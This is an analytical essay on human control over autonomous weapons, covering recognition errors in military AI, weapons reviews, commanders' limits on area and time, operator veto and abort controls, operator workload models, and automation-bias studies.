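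Showing the software's score would not solve the problem if the software has no category for the object in view. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this with radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. The training images showed 30 types from both a shallow and a steep angle, but the other 10 only from the shallow angle. On steep-angle images of those 10 types, the network identified only 9% correctly and assigned 89.5% to one of the 30 types whose training images included that angle. An operator would have seen the name of a familiar vehicle, with nothing on the screen to suggest a gap in the training data.

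Shaya suggests that, even without a better network, the software can compare the radar's angle, which is always known, with the angles in the training images and refer the case to an analyst if the difference is large. Designers have to build this warning in advance, because an operator cannot see what is missing from the training data. Trabucco warns that when an interface hides uncertainty or limits how operators can override the system, their power to intervene becomes largely symbolic, and people already tend to accept a machine's output too readily.

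### Which test results are good enough

Testers choose the conditions in which to try the weapon, and senior officials usually decide whether the results justify putting it into service. Testers need a lot of evidence to show that the error rate is low. If they show the drone 1,500 harmless objects and it mistakes none of them for a target, they can be about 95% confident that it would mistake fewer than 0.2% of such objects. This holds only if the 1,500 objects are a fair sample of what the drone will meet in war, so pictures of the same few lorries would prove much less.

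The labels in the test data also have to be correct. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) found that inconsistent and misaligned labels made drone detectors' test scores less reliable. The same detectors consistently misclassified aircraft as drones.

Stein and colleagues, most of whom work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, measured how much camouflage affects recognition. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, all without camouflage, and repeated the training three times. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a detector both identifies and locates vehicles. The detector scored 86.6 on 190 photographs of seven of these types without camouflage, and 56.8 on 303 photographs of the same seven types with camouflage. Foliage lowered the score most, to 54.1.

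The researchers recovered part of the loss by using an image-editing model to add camouflage to some training pictures. The best version raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, still well below 86.6. But it lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9 on vehicles under multi-spectral camouflage, which mainly changes their surface texture and leaves their shape visible.

These numbers don't measure how often a weapon would attack civilians. Every vehicle in the test was military, and most of the photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle was easy to see, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Mistakes of that kind can still be deadly, because confusing two of the tanks in the test, the Russian T-90 and the German Leopard 2, could lead an army to fire on its own side.

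Shaya found that accuracy fell much more when the background changed. A network learned to recognise the 40 civilian vehicle types from radar images taken at two simple sites, one of sandstone and one of bare soil. It classified 96.8% of new images from the same sites correctly, but only 22.8% of images from a factory, a city and a woodland. Random guessing would have been right 2.5% of the time.

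Shaya then removed the vehicles from the images and trained the network on the backgrounds alone. It still identified the missing vehicle 75.6% of the time at the familiar sites, but only 6.9% of the time at the new ones. The ground around the vehicles had indicated the answer, much as snow did in the pictures of wolves and huskies. Training on the vehicles without their backgrounds raised accuracy at the new sites only to 30.8%. In a separate experiment, accuracy fell by 15 to 20 percentage points for every 15 degrees between the viewing angle in the test and the nearest angle in training.

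Naming one of 40 civilian models is harder than deciding whether something is a missile launcher, so a weapon might not fail this badly. But the problem isn't limited to Shaya's network. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the images, tested a range of other methods and reported no good way to handle changes in scene and angle. The testers' choice of site would effectively decide whether the system was approved, because an official who saw only the 96.8% might reasonably approve it, while one who saw the 22.8% would probably reject it.

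More testing can reduce this problem but not remove it. Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns* that some failures of autonomous systems are inevitable but impossible to anticipate. Officials who approve a weapon are therefore also judging how much harm an unforeseen failure could do.

### What a weapons review can examine

The weapons review lets lawyers examine these decisions together before the weapon enters service. According to the ICRC, a weapon's reliability depends on whether its target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, how accurately its sensors detect what they need to, how dependable its software is, and how accurately it strikes. A reviewer can ask for evidence on each point. For the drone, the reviewer might check which civilian lookalikes were in the training data, ask who chose the threshold and why, and compare the test sites with the places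 where the army expects to fight. The reviewer could then approve the drone only for areas with little civilian traffic.

A review matters more when the data and the weapon come from different countries. Slovo i Dilo reports that Ukraine's licences for its combat data have no separate human rights provisions, and that Ukraine considers the home governments of companies that get access responsible for following the Geneva Conventions. A British-made weapon trained on Ukrainian footage would thus depend on Britain's review, even if the British engineers had never watched the footage.

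GIGA (2026), a policy paper from a German research institute, objects that a review before deployment is meaningless if the weapon keeps learning afterwards. It accepts that reviewers can in principle assess software that uses *offline learning*, in which training ends before deployment. With *online learning*, the software keeps changing during operations, so it will differ from the version the reviewers approved and may pick up new errors that nobody notices.

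The usual reply is that states can review the changed weapon again, as the ICRC's reading of the law already requires. They can do this when engineers retrain the software on new data and install the update between missions, but if the software changes during an attack, no lawyer could review the new version before the weapon fired. The ICRC concludes that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore already unlawful. So GIGA's objection is strong against online learning during an attack, but not against machine learning in general.

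Repeated reviews still take work, because Ukraine continually adds new footage to its platform and companies may want to update their models often. Somebody has to decide which updates are large enough to need a new review. Reviewers also have to test more than what the update was meant to improve. The artificial camouflage that Stein and colleagues added made their detector better overall but worse on multi-spectral camouflage, a fault that a test on foliage alone would have missed.

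A review can also become outdated even if the weapon doesn't change. If enemy crews start covering their launchers with branches, a drone's old test scores would no longer reflect how well it recognises those launchers. But the duty to review modified weapons would not obviously apply, because nobody has modified the drone.

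## How commanders fix judgment before launch

Commanders have recent intelligence about a particular place and time, which engineers and reviewers lack. If enemy crews start hiding their launchers under branches after the weapons review, the commander planning the next mission can take that into account. But unlike an operator, the commander decides before the weapon has found anything. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) treats the decision to activate a weapon for a particular purpose as a stage of human control separate from the weapon's development.

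### What each limit does

The commander of an autonomous weapon can rule out many possible strikes but doesn't choose the exact one. According to the ICRC, commanders must make sure that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. They can do this only if the range of possible outcomes is small, so the ICRC wants a treaty to require strict limits.

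Limiting the *target type* rules out whole categories of outcome. The ICRC favours targets whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike. A missile launcher will still be military in two hours, but a lorry that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers may be back in civilian use by the time a drone finds it. This limit governs only what the drone looks for, so the drone can still misidentify something else as a launcher.

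The *area* determines how many objects the drone could mistake for a target. Suppose there are five lorries per square kilometre and the drone falsely matches 2% of them. If it inspects every lorry, it will make an average of 10 false matches in 100 square kilometres, but only 0.4 in four square kilometres. The commander can also choose a road that the army has closed, or leave out the streets around a clinic.

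A longer *duration* gives people and vehicles more time to move. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes an American anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile from the early 1980s. If the missile found no ship at the expected position, it searched the whole area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles after half an hour, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the area would be four times as large and might contain many more merchant ships.

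A maximum *number of engagements* limits the total damage but doesn't make any single strike more accurate. If half of the drone's matches are wrong, as in the rural district described earlier, ten strikes would hit about five wrong objects, while a drone limited to one strike could hit at most one. A low cap also lets people study the drone's recordings and learn from mistakes before sending it out again.

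*Rules of engagement* are a military's orders about when, against what and on whose authority its forces may use force. Engineers can turn some of these rules, such as a ban on strikes within 500 metres of a hospital, into settings. A rule that allows fire only at people who show hostile intent is much harder to turn into a setting. A commander bound by such a rule would need to use a different weapon, or use the autonomous one where intent is unlikely to need judging.

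Strict limits of one kind can sometimes make up for loose limits of another. Work describes CAPTOR, a mine that the United States fielded in 1979. The mine, a torpedo in a capsule anchored in deep water, listened for Soviet submarines and could attack one without further human involvement. Work considers the risk of a wrong strike extremely low, because no civilian objects were at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were.

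The United States made the opposite judgment about a weapon for use over land. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was much like the drone in the invented example. Its developers wanted it to find mobile missile launchers that fired and then hid. According to Work, it could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) and destroy any object that matched its library of approved targets. Tests were successful, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it. They worried about wrong strikes, especially over larger search areas or on longer missions. A data link could have let a person intervene, but would have raised the cost and given the enemy something new to attack.

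### Harpy

Israel fielded the Harpy, a weapon that searches for radars over land and dives into its target. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls it "fully autonomous and independent" in the brochure *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025). The company also describes it there as "fire and forget", meaning that its users don't have to guide it after launch.

StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016) explains that radar crews can protect themselves by switching on for only a few seconds. An aircraft carrying a radar-seeking missile may then be unable to locate the radar before the signal stops. Harpy can wait in the air for the radar to come back on. But a mission can last up to nine hours, so the commander's information may be badly out of date when Harpy strikes.

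In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) concludes that the last human decision is to launch Harpy, rather than to attack a particular radar. In June 2015, a spokesperson for the manufacturer had told Saxon that there was always a "man-in-the-loop" when its systems acquired targets, and that the loitering mode did not exist in current systems. But Saxon quotes promotional material in which the company says Harpy "loiters for many hours, detecting and attacking emitting targets". The 2025 brochure again calls the weapon fully autonomous, so most of the company's public statements support Saxon's reading. These statements describe what Harpy can do, not what limits commanders have set for it in combat.

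*Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) lists Harpy as one of six examples of robotic systems with various degrees of autonomy and lethality, alongside the Phalanx and guard robots on the border between the two Koreas. Saxon overstates this by writing that Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur, "singled out" Harpy. Heyns wanted states to pause work on lethal autonomous robots. He argued that the technology develops in small steps, which makes it hard to say where the line should be. He also wrote that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, but Harpy seems to fit his own definition, which is essentially the Pentagon's.

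Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* cites the military analyst Paul Scharre's distinction between Harpy and HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. People direct HARM at a target, which the missile has only a short flight to find. Harpy's users may not know of any particular radar when they launch it, so they need to know which radars might switch on in the area over several hours, including any that belong to an airport or to their own side, and what is next to each possible site.

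Many other loitering munitions reportedly require an operator to approve each strike. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) attributes this to uncertainty about when and where the weapon will strike, and to the number and variety of civilians and objects on the ground. Harpy's manufacturer, IAI, says it also offers a smaller version, Mini Harpy, with a choice between full autonomy and a person in the loop. The company told Janes, a defence publisher, that Mini Harpy's operators can stop an attack at any stage. Live control of such a weapon is therefore technically possible, at least within Mini Harpy's range of 100 km, and an army that does without it chooses to. Bode and Watts (2023) argue that loitering munitions have already set troubling precedents for human control.

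### How a commander's assessment ages

Suppose the commander in the drone example knows at 14:00 that there are no civilians in the search area. Civilians enter at random, on average once every five hours. In any given minute, the chance that somebody enters is about 1 in 300. The chance that nobody has entered after two hours is therefore 299/300 multiplied by itself 120 times, or about 67%. After *t* hours, it is

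P(no civilian has entered) = exp(−0.2*t*)

where 0.2 is the average number of entries per hour.

| Time since the commander's information was correct | Chance that no civilian has entered |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 6 hours | 30% |
| 9 hours, Harpy's longest mission | 17% |

A commander who wanted the chance to stay above 99% could run the drone for only three minutes. The chance starts to fall when somebody last observed the area, not at launch. If the reconnaissance pictures were already an hour old at 14:00, the chance would be 55% by the end of the two-hour mission.

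A commander's assessment of who is in the area goes out of date more slowly when the area is smaller. If the number of entries is proportional to the length of the border, shrinking the area from 10 km by 10 km to 2 km by 2 km reduces the rate from 0.2 to 0.04 entries an hour. The chance that nobody has entered would then be 99% after 15 minutes and 92% after two hours.

The formula holds only if the area is empty at the start, the average rate stays constant, and one arrival does not make another more or less likely. Real traffic often does not meet the last two conditions. If the two hours fall in the morning rush, when somebody enters once an hour on average, the chance that nobody has entered drops to 14%. People fleeing a bombardment may arrive together, so a single entry could be a group of two hundred.

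The formula also leaves out where the civilians go. Someone who enters the area eight kilometres from the nearest launcher may be in no danger, and may leave before the drone fires. The chance that the drone will harm a civilian could therefore be much lower than the 33% chance that somebody has entered after two hours. Other changes can matter too. Enemy crews may surrender, friendly troops may advance into the area, or the two sides may agree a ceasefire. If one such event also happens every five hours on average, independently of the civilian traffic, the chance that nothing relevant has changed after two hours is only 45%.

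Ordinary weapons have the same problem, but for a shorter time. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, imagines a soldier who fires a missile at an ammunition depot, where dozens of civilians arrive while the missile is in the air. At the rate in the example, the chance that nobody enters during a two-minute flight is 99.3%. This missile differs from a nine-hour Harpy mission only in degree, but the difference is very large.

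An assessment made well before an attack can still be sound, because a commander can plan for change. The ICRC expects commanders to account for all reasonably foreseeable changes. A commander who knows that somebody enters an area every five hours cannot treat it as empty for two hours, and should judge the attack on the basis that civilians may be present. It is disputed whether such an advance assessment can settle the legal question.

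Heller, a professor of international law, thinks a major advantage of deciding in advance is that people who program and activate weapons can usually reason slowly. Soldiers and live operators have to decide quickly under stress, and are more prone to bias and error. Heller therefore prefers what the engineer M.L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Under this approach, people would select a lawful target or class of targets before the fighting and make sure that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers.

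This is a good reason to make as many decisions as possible before launch, but a commander who reasons carefully at 14:00 cannot know that a bus will arrive at 15:50. Commanders may also be less calm than Heller suggests if enemy missiles threaten their aircraft while they plan. Certification is most convincing where the relevant facts are unlikely to change, as with CAPTOR in deep water.

### The CNAS principles

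Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, tried to write down what commanders owe when they use such weapons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published his seven proposed principles in April 2021. He offered them to the Pentagon as a supplement to Directive 3000.09, which he considered too vague about the link between a person's decision to use a weapon and what the weapon then does. In short, they are:

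1. A responsible chain of command must guide and oversee every use, and must lay down the objectives, rules of engagement and limits.
2. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill someone, including by activating an autonomous weapon.
3. People cannot transfer their responsibility for using force to machines, and people must make the legal determinations.
4. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must know enough about its expected performance, the target, the surroundings and the presence of civilians to judge whether the attack is lawful.
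5. Once a person has started the sequence, the weapon may complete it without further oversight, within the authorised limits, including those on area and time.
6. Human judgment is sufficient if the strike is part of a sequence tied directly to a person's deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack. Live supervision is optional and depends on the circumstances.
7. Commanders must act on evidence that the weapon is not behaving as expected or is breaking the rules, and must investigate any unintended attack on civilians.

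Work defends optional supervision by citing an American bomb that releases 40 small "skeets", each of which finds and attacks an armoured vehicle. The skeets strike within seconds, so supervising them all would take 40 operators. Work also warns that a general requirement for live supervision could push commanders towards unguided weapons, which are less precise and could harm more civilians.

The example is convincing for skeets, which a commander releases over a known group of vehicles in an area of about 460 by 150 metres. It is much less convincing for Harpy. A shortage of operators is not a good reason to leave Harpy unsupervised, because one person could supervise a single munition for nine hours if a link were available. Distance, jamming and cost are better reasons, but the commander's information can still go out of date.

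The principles are also vague where a commander would most need guidance. They require limits on area and time but don't specify how strict the limits should be, or when a strike counts as "tied directly" to a decision. A skeet that hits a tank in the chosen column clearly qualifies, but it is less clear that a Harpy does when it finds and hits an unknown radar in its eighth hour of flight. The duty to act on signs of trouble is weaker for a weapon that nobody can recall, because the commander can only refuse to launch the next one.

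Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) would make the required control depend more on the setting. They object to leaving a weapon without human restraint after deployment, especially among civilians, but accept that milder control may be enough for certain defensive systems and for weapons in very limited environments. The case for milder control would be good for CAPTOR and poor for a drone over farmland.

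### What a commander has to know

Work's fourth principle raises the question of how much information is enough. One possible reply to demands for more understanding is that commanders need to know what a weapon does, but don't need to understand its code, just as they don't need to understand the physics of a bomb. They can leave the rest to engineers and testers.

It is true that very few commanders could read the code, and reading a trained network's millions of numbers would not tell them whether it confuses lorries with launchers. Commanders have always relied on summaries. One summary for a bomb is the *circular error probable*, the radius of the circle around the target within which half of the bombs fall. Work gives a figure of 3,300 feet, about a kilometre, for American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War. A commander who knows this number can see, without knowing any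 ballistics, that bombing a factory will endanger the surrounding streets.

But unlike a bomb's blast, the reliability of the drone's matches depends on whether nearby vehicles look like tanks, which is why it was so much worse in the rural district than on the closed road. The commander therefore can't rely on a single accuracy figure, as with a bomb's circular error probable, and has to know how the drone's performance changes with the setting.

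The ICRC says a commander using a guided bomb, which is not an autonomous weapon, needs to know whether it steers by satellite signals or by laser, because false signals can mislead the first kind and smoke can block the second. For an autonomous weapon, the ICRC wants users to understand the sensors, the target profile and the likely effects in the actual circumstances, including the risk of errors, malfunctions and enemy deception. In its view, activating a weapon without knowing what, if anything, besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack.

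A commander using the drone would need to know which harmless objects have triggered it in tests and whether any of them are common in the search area. The commander would also need to know the season, terrain and camouflage in those tests, and whether the drone fires or holds fire when its sensors disagree. A commander who learns that the drone has mistaken farm lorries under netting for launchers can postpone the mission until after the harvest or choose another weapon. Commanders can use this information without knowing how to program, but someone has to give it to them.

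Heller describes a case in which an autonomous weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of police officers. The programmer knew about the flaw, but the officer who activated the weapon did not. Heller argues that somebody can still be criminally responsible, since a court could convict the programmer even though it could not convict the officer. For the victims, the more important failure came before launch, because the officer could have kept the weapon away from police stations but didn't know why that mattered, and the programmer, who did know, was not planning the mission.

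Some failures will be unknown to everyone, including the testers, before the first mission. Work warns commanders not to expect too much of AI, because it is brittle in unexpected circumstances. A commander can still limit the damage these failures do. If a drone with an undiscovered fault is allowed only two strikes before it has to return, it can destroy at most two wrong vehicles, however many it would have mistaken for targets in two hours.

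## What an operator can do while an attack is under way

A commander's limits stay the same after launch, but an operator watching the drone can respond to things the commander couldn't have known. Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* reports that Laurent Gisel of the ICRC noted in Geneva in August 2026 that these can include a surrender or a situation nobody anticipated. The operator's options depend on the kind of live control the army has set up.

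### Approving, vetoing, adjusting and aborting

If the operator *approves each engagement*, the drone picks a vehicle but fires only if the operator says yes. With a *veto*, the drone alerts the operator that it is about to fire, then fires unless the operator objects within a time limit, such as a minute. *Adjusting the mission* means changing the search area, the target types, the end time or the number of strikes while the drone is in the air. *Aborting* means calling off a strike or ending the whole mission.

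Each form of control needs a working link, enough time, enough information and a real power to refuse, but the details differ.

| | Link | Time | Information | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | Working in both directions before every strike | Until the target moves or hides | What this object is and who is near it | Superiors accept that some targets will escape |
| Vetoing | Working in both directions throughout the countdown | Less than the countdown | The same as for approval | An objection stops the strike without anyone else's consent |
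| Adjusting | May be intermittent | Often several minutes | The wider situation, such as traffic, friendly troops and new orders | Authority to change the commander's limits, or quick access to the commander |
| Aborting | Commands must reach the drone, but video is not always necessary | Until release, or until impact if the missile can still turn away | One good reason to stop | A command that the drone's software always obeys |

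Approval and a veto differ most when the operator does nothing. Suppose the operator is too busy to look at one alert in ten. If the drone needs approval for each strike, it doesn't carry out those strikes, but if the operator only has a veto, it carries them out without human review. A broken link has the same effect as an operator who doesn't respond, unless engineers have programmed the drone to hold fire when it loses contact.

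Operators who approve or veto strikes also have to understand what they are looking at. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2025 article, considers a fighter pilot who supervises armed drones during combat. If the software rapidly offers a list of targets, the pilot might not notice that the software has wrongly marked a civilian aircraft as a threat.

More time would not always help. Cummings's 2025 paper *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* describes a plant in Iraq that the United States bombed in 1991. A sign in English identified it as a baby milk plant, but the Americans said the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons. People still disagree about whether it was a legitimate target. An operator could have watched live video of the building all day without finding out what was inside.

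An operator can save a lot of work by adjusting the mission instead of vetoing strikes one at a time. If the drone keeps stopping at buses on one road, for example, the operator can put that road off limits. Trabucco wrote in Just Security that operators guide a weapon by authorising updates and adjustments that keep it in line with the commander's intent and the law. But an operator who adds a road to the search area is making a decision that normally belongs to the commander. An army could sensibly let operators tighten the limits on their own but require the commander's consent to loosen them.

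Of the operator's options, an abort command requires the least knowledge of any particular target. After the 15:00 ceasefire, the operator can order the drone home without knowing what it has found. The command is also the main defence against the "runaway failure" that worries McFarland.

When a weapon fires quickly, an abort command may only limit the damage. An attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react, according to Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). A Phalanx gun fires about 37 rounds in that time.

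The last column of the table is partly about software and partly about how the army is organised. Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish two tasks in achieving meaningful human control. One is to ensure good human involvement through training and design, and the other, which they consider more crucial, is to reserve certain powers for human operators alone. But reserving a power does little good if operators are afraid to use it. An operator who has to justify every refusal to a superior, but no approvals, will probably refuse too rarely.

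### When the link fails

All four forms of control depend on a communications link between the operator and the weapon, which enemies try to break. Horowitz told Schneider that Russian jamming constantly interrupted Ukrainian drone pilots. Ukrainians have been working on fibre-optic cables that stretch for kilometres behind the drone. Radio jamming doesn't affect these cables, but they can be cut.

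A link can also be too slow for an operator to act in time. In 2023 the US Air Force lost an MQ-9 drone after a Russian jet flew very close to it, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rules for protecting itself in that situation, and Cummings writes that time delays prevented its remote supervisors from intervening.

Some users now launch drones knowing that nobody will be able to intervene. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier, probably the first in which autonomous drones killed people. Ten drones dived into a field and killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". When nobody can intervene after launch, the choice of area is almost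 the only protection for anyone who is there by accident.

In July 2026, Russian drones that were beyond their operators' control attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, reports that the drones' developers had trained them to attack fuel canisters, some of them near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing them. Moffett calls this the first reported case of lethal autonomous weapons being used against civilians, though the civilians were not the intended target.

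A working link might have saved these three people if an operator had noticed the error in time to steer the drone away, but it would not necessarily have corrected the other fault. Somebody decided before launch to treat all fuel canisters as targets, which Moffett thinks probably amounts to a war crime. An operator with orders to attack them might have approved the same target.

### How many drones one person can supervise

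Suppose the link works perfectly, each drone raises six alerts an hour, and the operator takes 30 seconds to assess each alert. One drone then takes up three minutes of the operator's time every hour. Ten drones take up half of each hour, and twenty take up all of it.

By this count, an operator could manage eighteen drones and still have six minutes an hour to spare. But alerts do not arrive at neat intervals, so some have to wait while the operator deals with others. The simplest model of such a queue, called M/M/1, assumes that alerts arrive at random, that assessment times vary at random around their average, and that one person handles the alerts in order. If λ alerts arrive per minute and the operator can assess μ alerts per minute, the average wait before the operator starts on an alert is

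W = λ / [μ(μ − λ)]

Here μ is 2, and each drone adds 0.1 to λ. With ten drones, W is 1 / (2 × 1), or half a minute. With eighteen, it is 1.8 / (2 × 0.2), or four and a half minutes. The model also gives the share of alerts that the operator has not finished assessing after a minute.

| Drones | Share of time occupied | Average wait | Alerts still undecided after one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2 seconds | 15% |
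| 5 | 25% | 10 seconds | 22% |
| 10 | 50% | 30 seconds | 37% |
| 15 | 75% | 1.5 minutes | 61% |
| 18 | 90% | 4.5 minutes | 82% |
| 20 | 100% | Keeps growing | Almost all, in time |

The final column shows how often a one-minute veto would fail. With ten drones, the operator's workload looks manageable, but 37% of the strikes would go ahead before the operator had reached a decision. Even a single drone would sometimes fire too soon, because some assessments take longer than a minute. If the drones needed the operator's approval to strike, the same delays would let some launchers escape but would not cause any unchecked strikes.

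The model is rough and ignores operator fatigue. If every assessment took exactly 30 seconds, the average waits would be half as long. They would be longer if alerts came in bursts, as they would when several drones found the same convoy. An operator could shorten the queue by skipping any alert whose minute had already run out, but nobody would have checked those strikes.

An army can shorten the queue by having the operator spend less time on each alert. At ten seconds per alert, twenty drones would occupy only a third of the operator's time, and the queue would almost disappear. But reviewing alerts that quickly might also remove most of the benefit of having an operator.

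Ukraine's Avengers software, which finds targets in video from drones and other cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. It does not fire weapons, and people validate the targets. The article asks at what point this validation becomes a fiction because exhausted staff approve recommendations they can't properly re-examine. Spending 30 seconds on each target would take 100 hours a week, which three full-time analysts could manage on average. Spending five minutes on each would take 1,000 hours, or 25 analysts. The figure of 12,000 alone therefore doesn't show that people are approving targets blindly, because that also depends on how many analysts there are and how hard the targets are to judge.

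Some defensive weapons have no time to wait for an operator. The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor that destroys incoming drones without a person approving each interception. It argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could cause more military and civilian casualties than letting the interceptor fire under rules set in advance. This is a good argument for interceptors, because their targets are already on their way to kill somebody. It applies much less to a drone searching for parked launchers, because the army can usually accept letting a launcher escape.

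### How well people check a machine's advice

An operator with enough time may still accept a wrong alert because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment on this bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether the aircraft in each of ten pictures was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the participant could change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and varied at random whether the advice was right.

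Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

Changing an answer could be reasonable, because the advice was often right. Participants also had little reason to prefer their own answers, since they got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, even with no time limit. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who listens to AI than of how much harm this does.

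In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by looking carefully, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

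The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing (8.5% of rounds) than when testing was still under way (4.6%). For the civilians, this made almost no difference. Training may explain the difference between cadets and civilians, though Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The two surveys were also three years apart, and many people became more familiar with AI in that time.

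The researchers report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in about 44% of rounds and civilians in about 45%, much more often than either group accepted wrong advice. These figures probably exaggerate distrust, because the study counted someone as following advice only if they changed their answer, and a cadet who had already answered correctly had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, one would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice. The cadets' percentage is based on nearly that many, 516, so it seems to include many rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed.

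Supervising a drone also differs from this task in ways that probably make it harder. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, so it can't show how well they would concentrate in the sixth hour of a mission. It measured only whether people accept a wrong recommendation, not whether they notice a danger the software has failed to flag, such as the bus next to the launcher. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors with software that is consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. Improving the drone's accuracy could therefore make its operator more likely to miss the mistakes it still makes.

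People outside the military did much worse in a study of difficult questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 cases in which an AI model had low confidence in its answer. Participants who saw the model's suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The questions were not about weapons, but a drone that refers only its doubtful cases to a person would create a similar situation.

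In the rural district described earlier, the drone matches 19 real targets and about 20 other objects out of every 1,000 it inspects. By a rough calculation, an operator who approves 77% of the right matches and 61% of the wrong ones would allow about 15 strikes on real targets and 12 on harmless objects. The share of correct strikes would rise only from 49% to 55%, but the operator would still prevent nearly eight wrong strikes while missing about four real targets, so even a poor checker can save lives. An operator who approved 95% of the right matches and 10% of the wrong ones would raise the share to 90%.

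How the software presents its advice affects how well an operator uses it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested people who were checking facts with an AI assistant, in cases where the assistant's confidence was fairly low. One group saw the evidence the assistant had found but not its verdict. They were right 79.3% of the time when the hidden verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from 61.5% without help. No other form of assistance in the study helped when the verdict was correct without doing harm when it was wrong. The equivalent for a drone would be a screen that shows the operator the images without the software's label, such as "launcher". But operators would probably need longer to decide, so each could keep up with fewer drones.

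People's stated trust in machines is a poor guide to how they will behave. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants who received advice from a robot often doubted its moral understanding. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and nobody reported following the advice blindly. But in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants who had to identify enemies and civilians in simulated decisions to kill reversed their identifications when an AI agent disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random. Moral advice and identification call for different skills, so an operator might doubt a machine's ethics but still trust it to identify targets.

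Some apparent failures of operators are really decisions by their superiors. The Cipher Brief cites Gaza as a place where people have already rubber-stamped AI recommendations. Kahn and colleagues think early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that recommends people as targets, were probably wrong to say that operators had only seconds to decide. In their view, Israel's use of the system reflected the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, more careful operators might have changed little.

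### The downing of Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that connects its radars, computers and missiles. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Aegis among the systems that can, under certain conditions, engage targets without a person firing each shot, but in this case people decided to fire. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own mistaken judgment.

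The crew had most of what live control is thought to require. They were on the same ship as the weapon, so they did not depend on a remote link that an enemy could jam. They had correct data and the power to hold fire, but they lacked the time and calm to interpret the data properly. Adding another person to approve the shot might not have helped if that person also believed they were under attack.

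Kahn and colleagues present the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to trust it. People may instead have trusted their first impression too much, whatever the source of the contrary information. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate these explanations.

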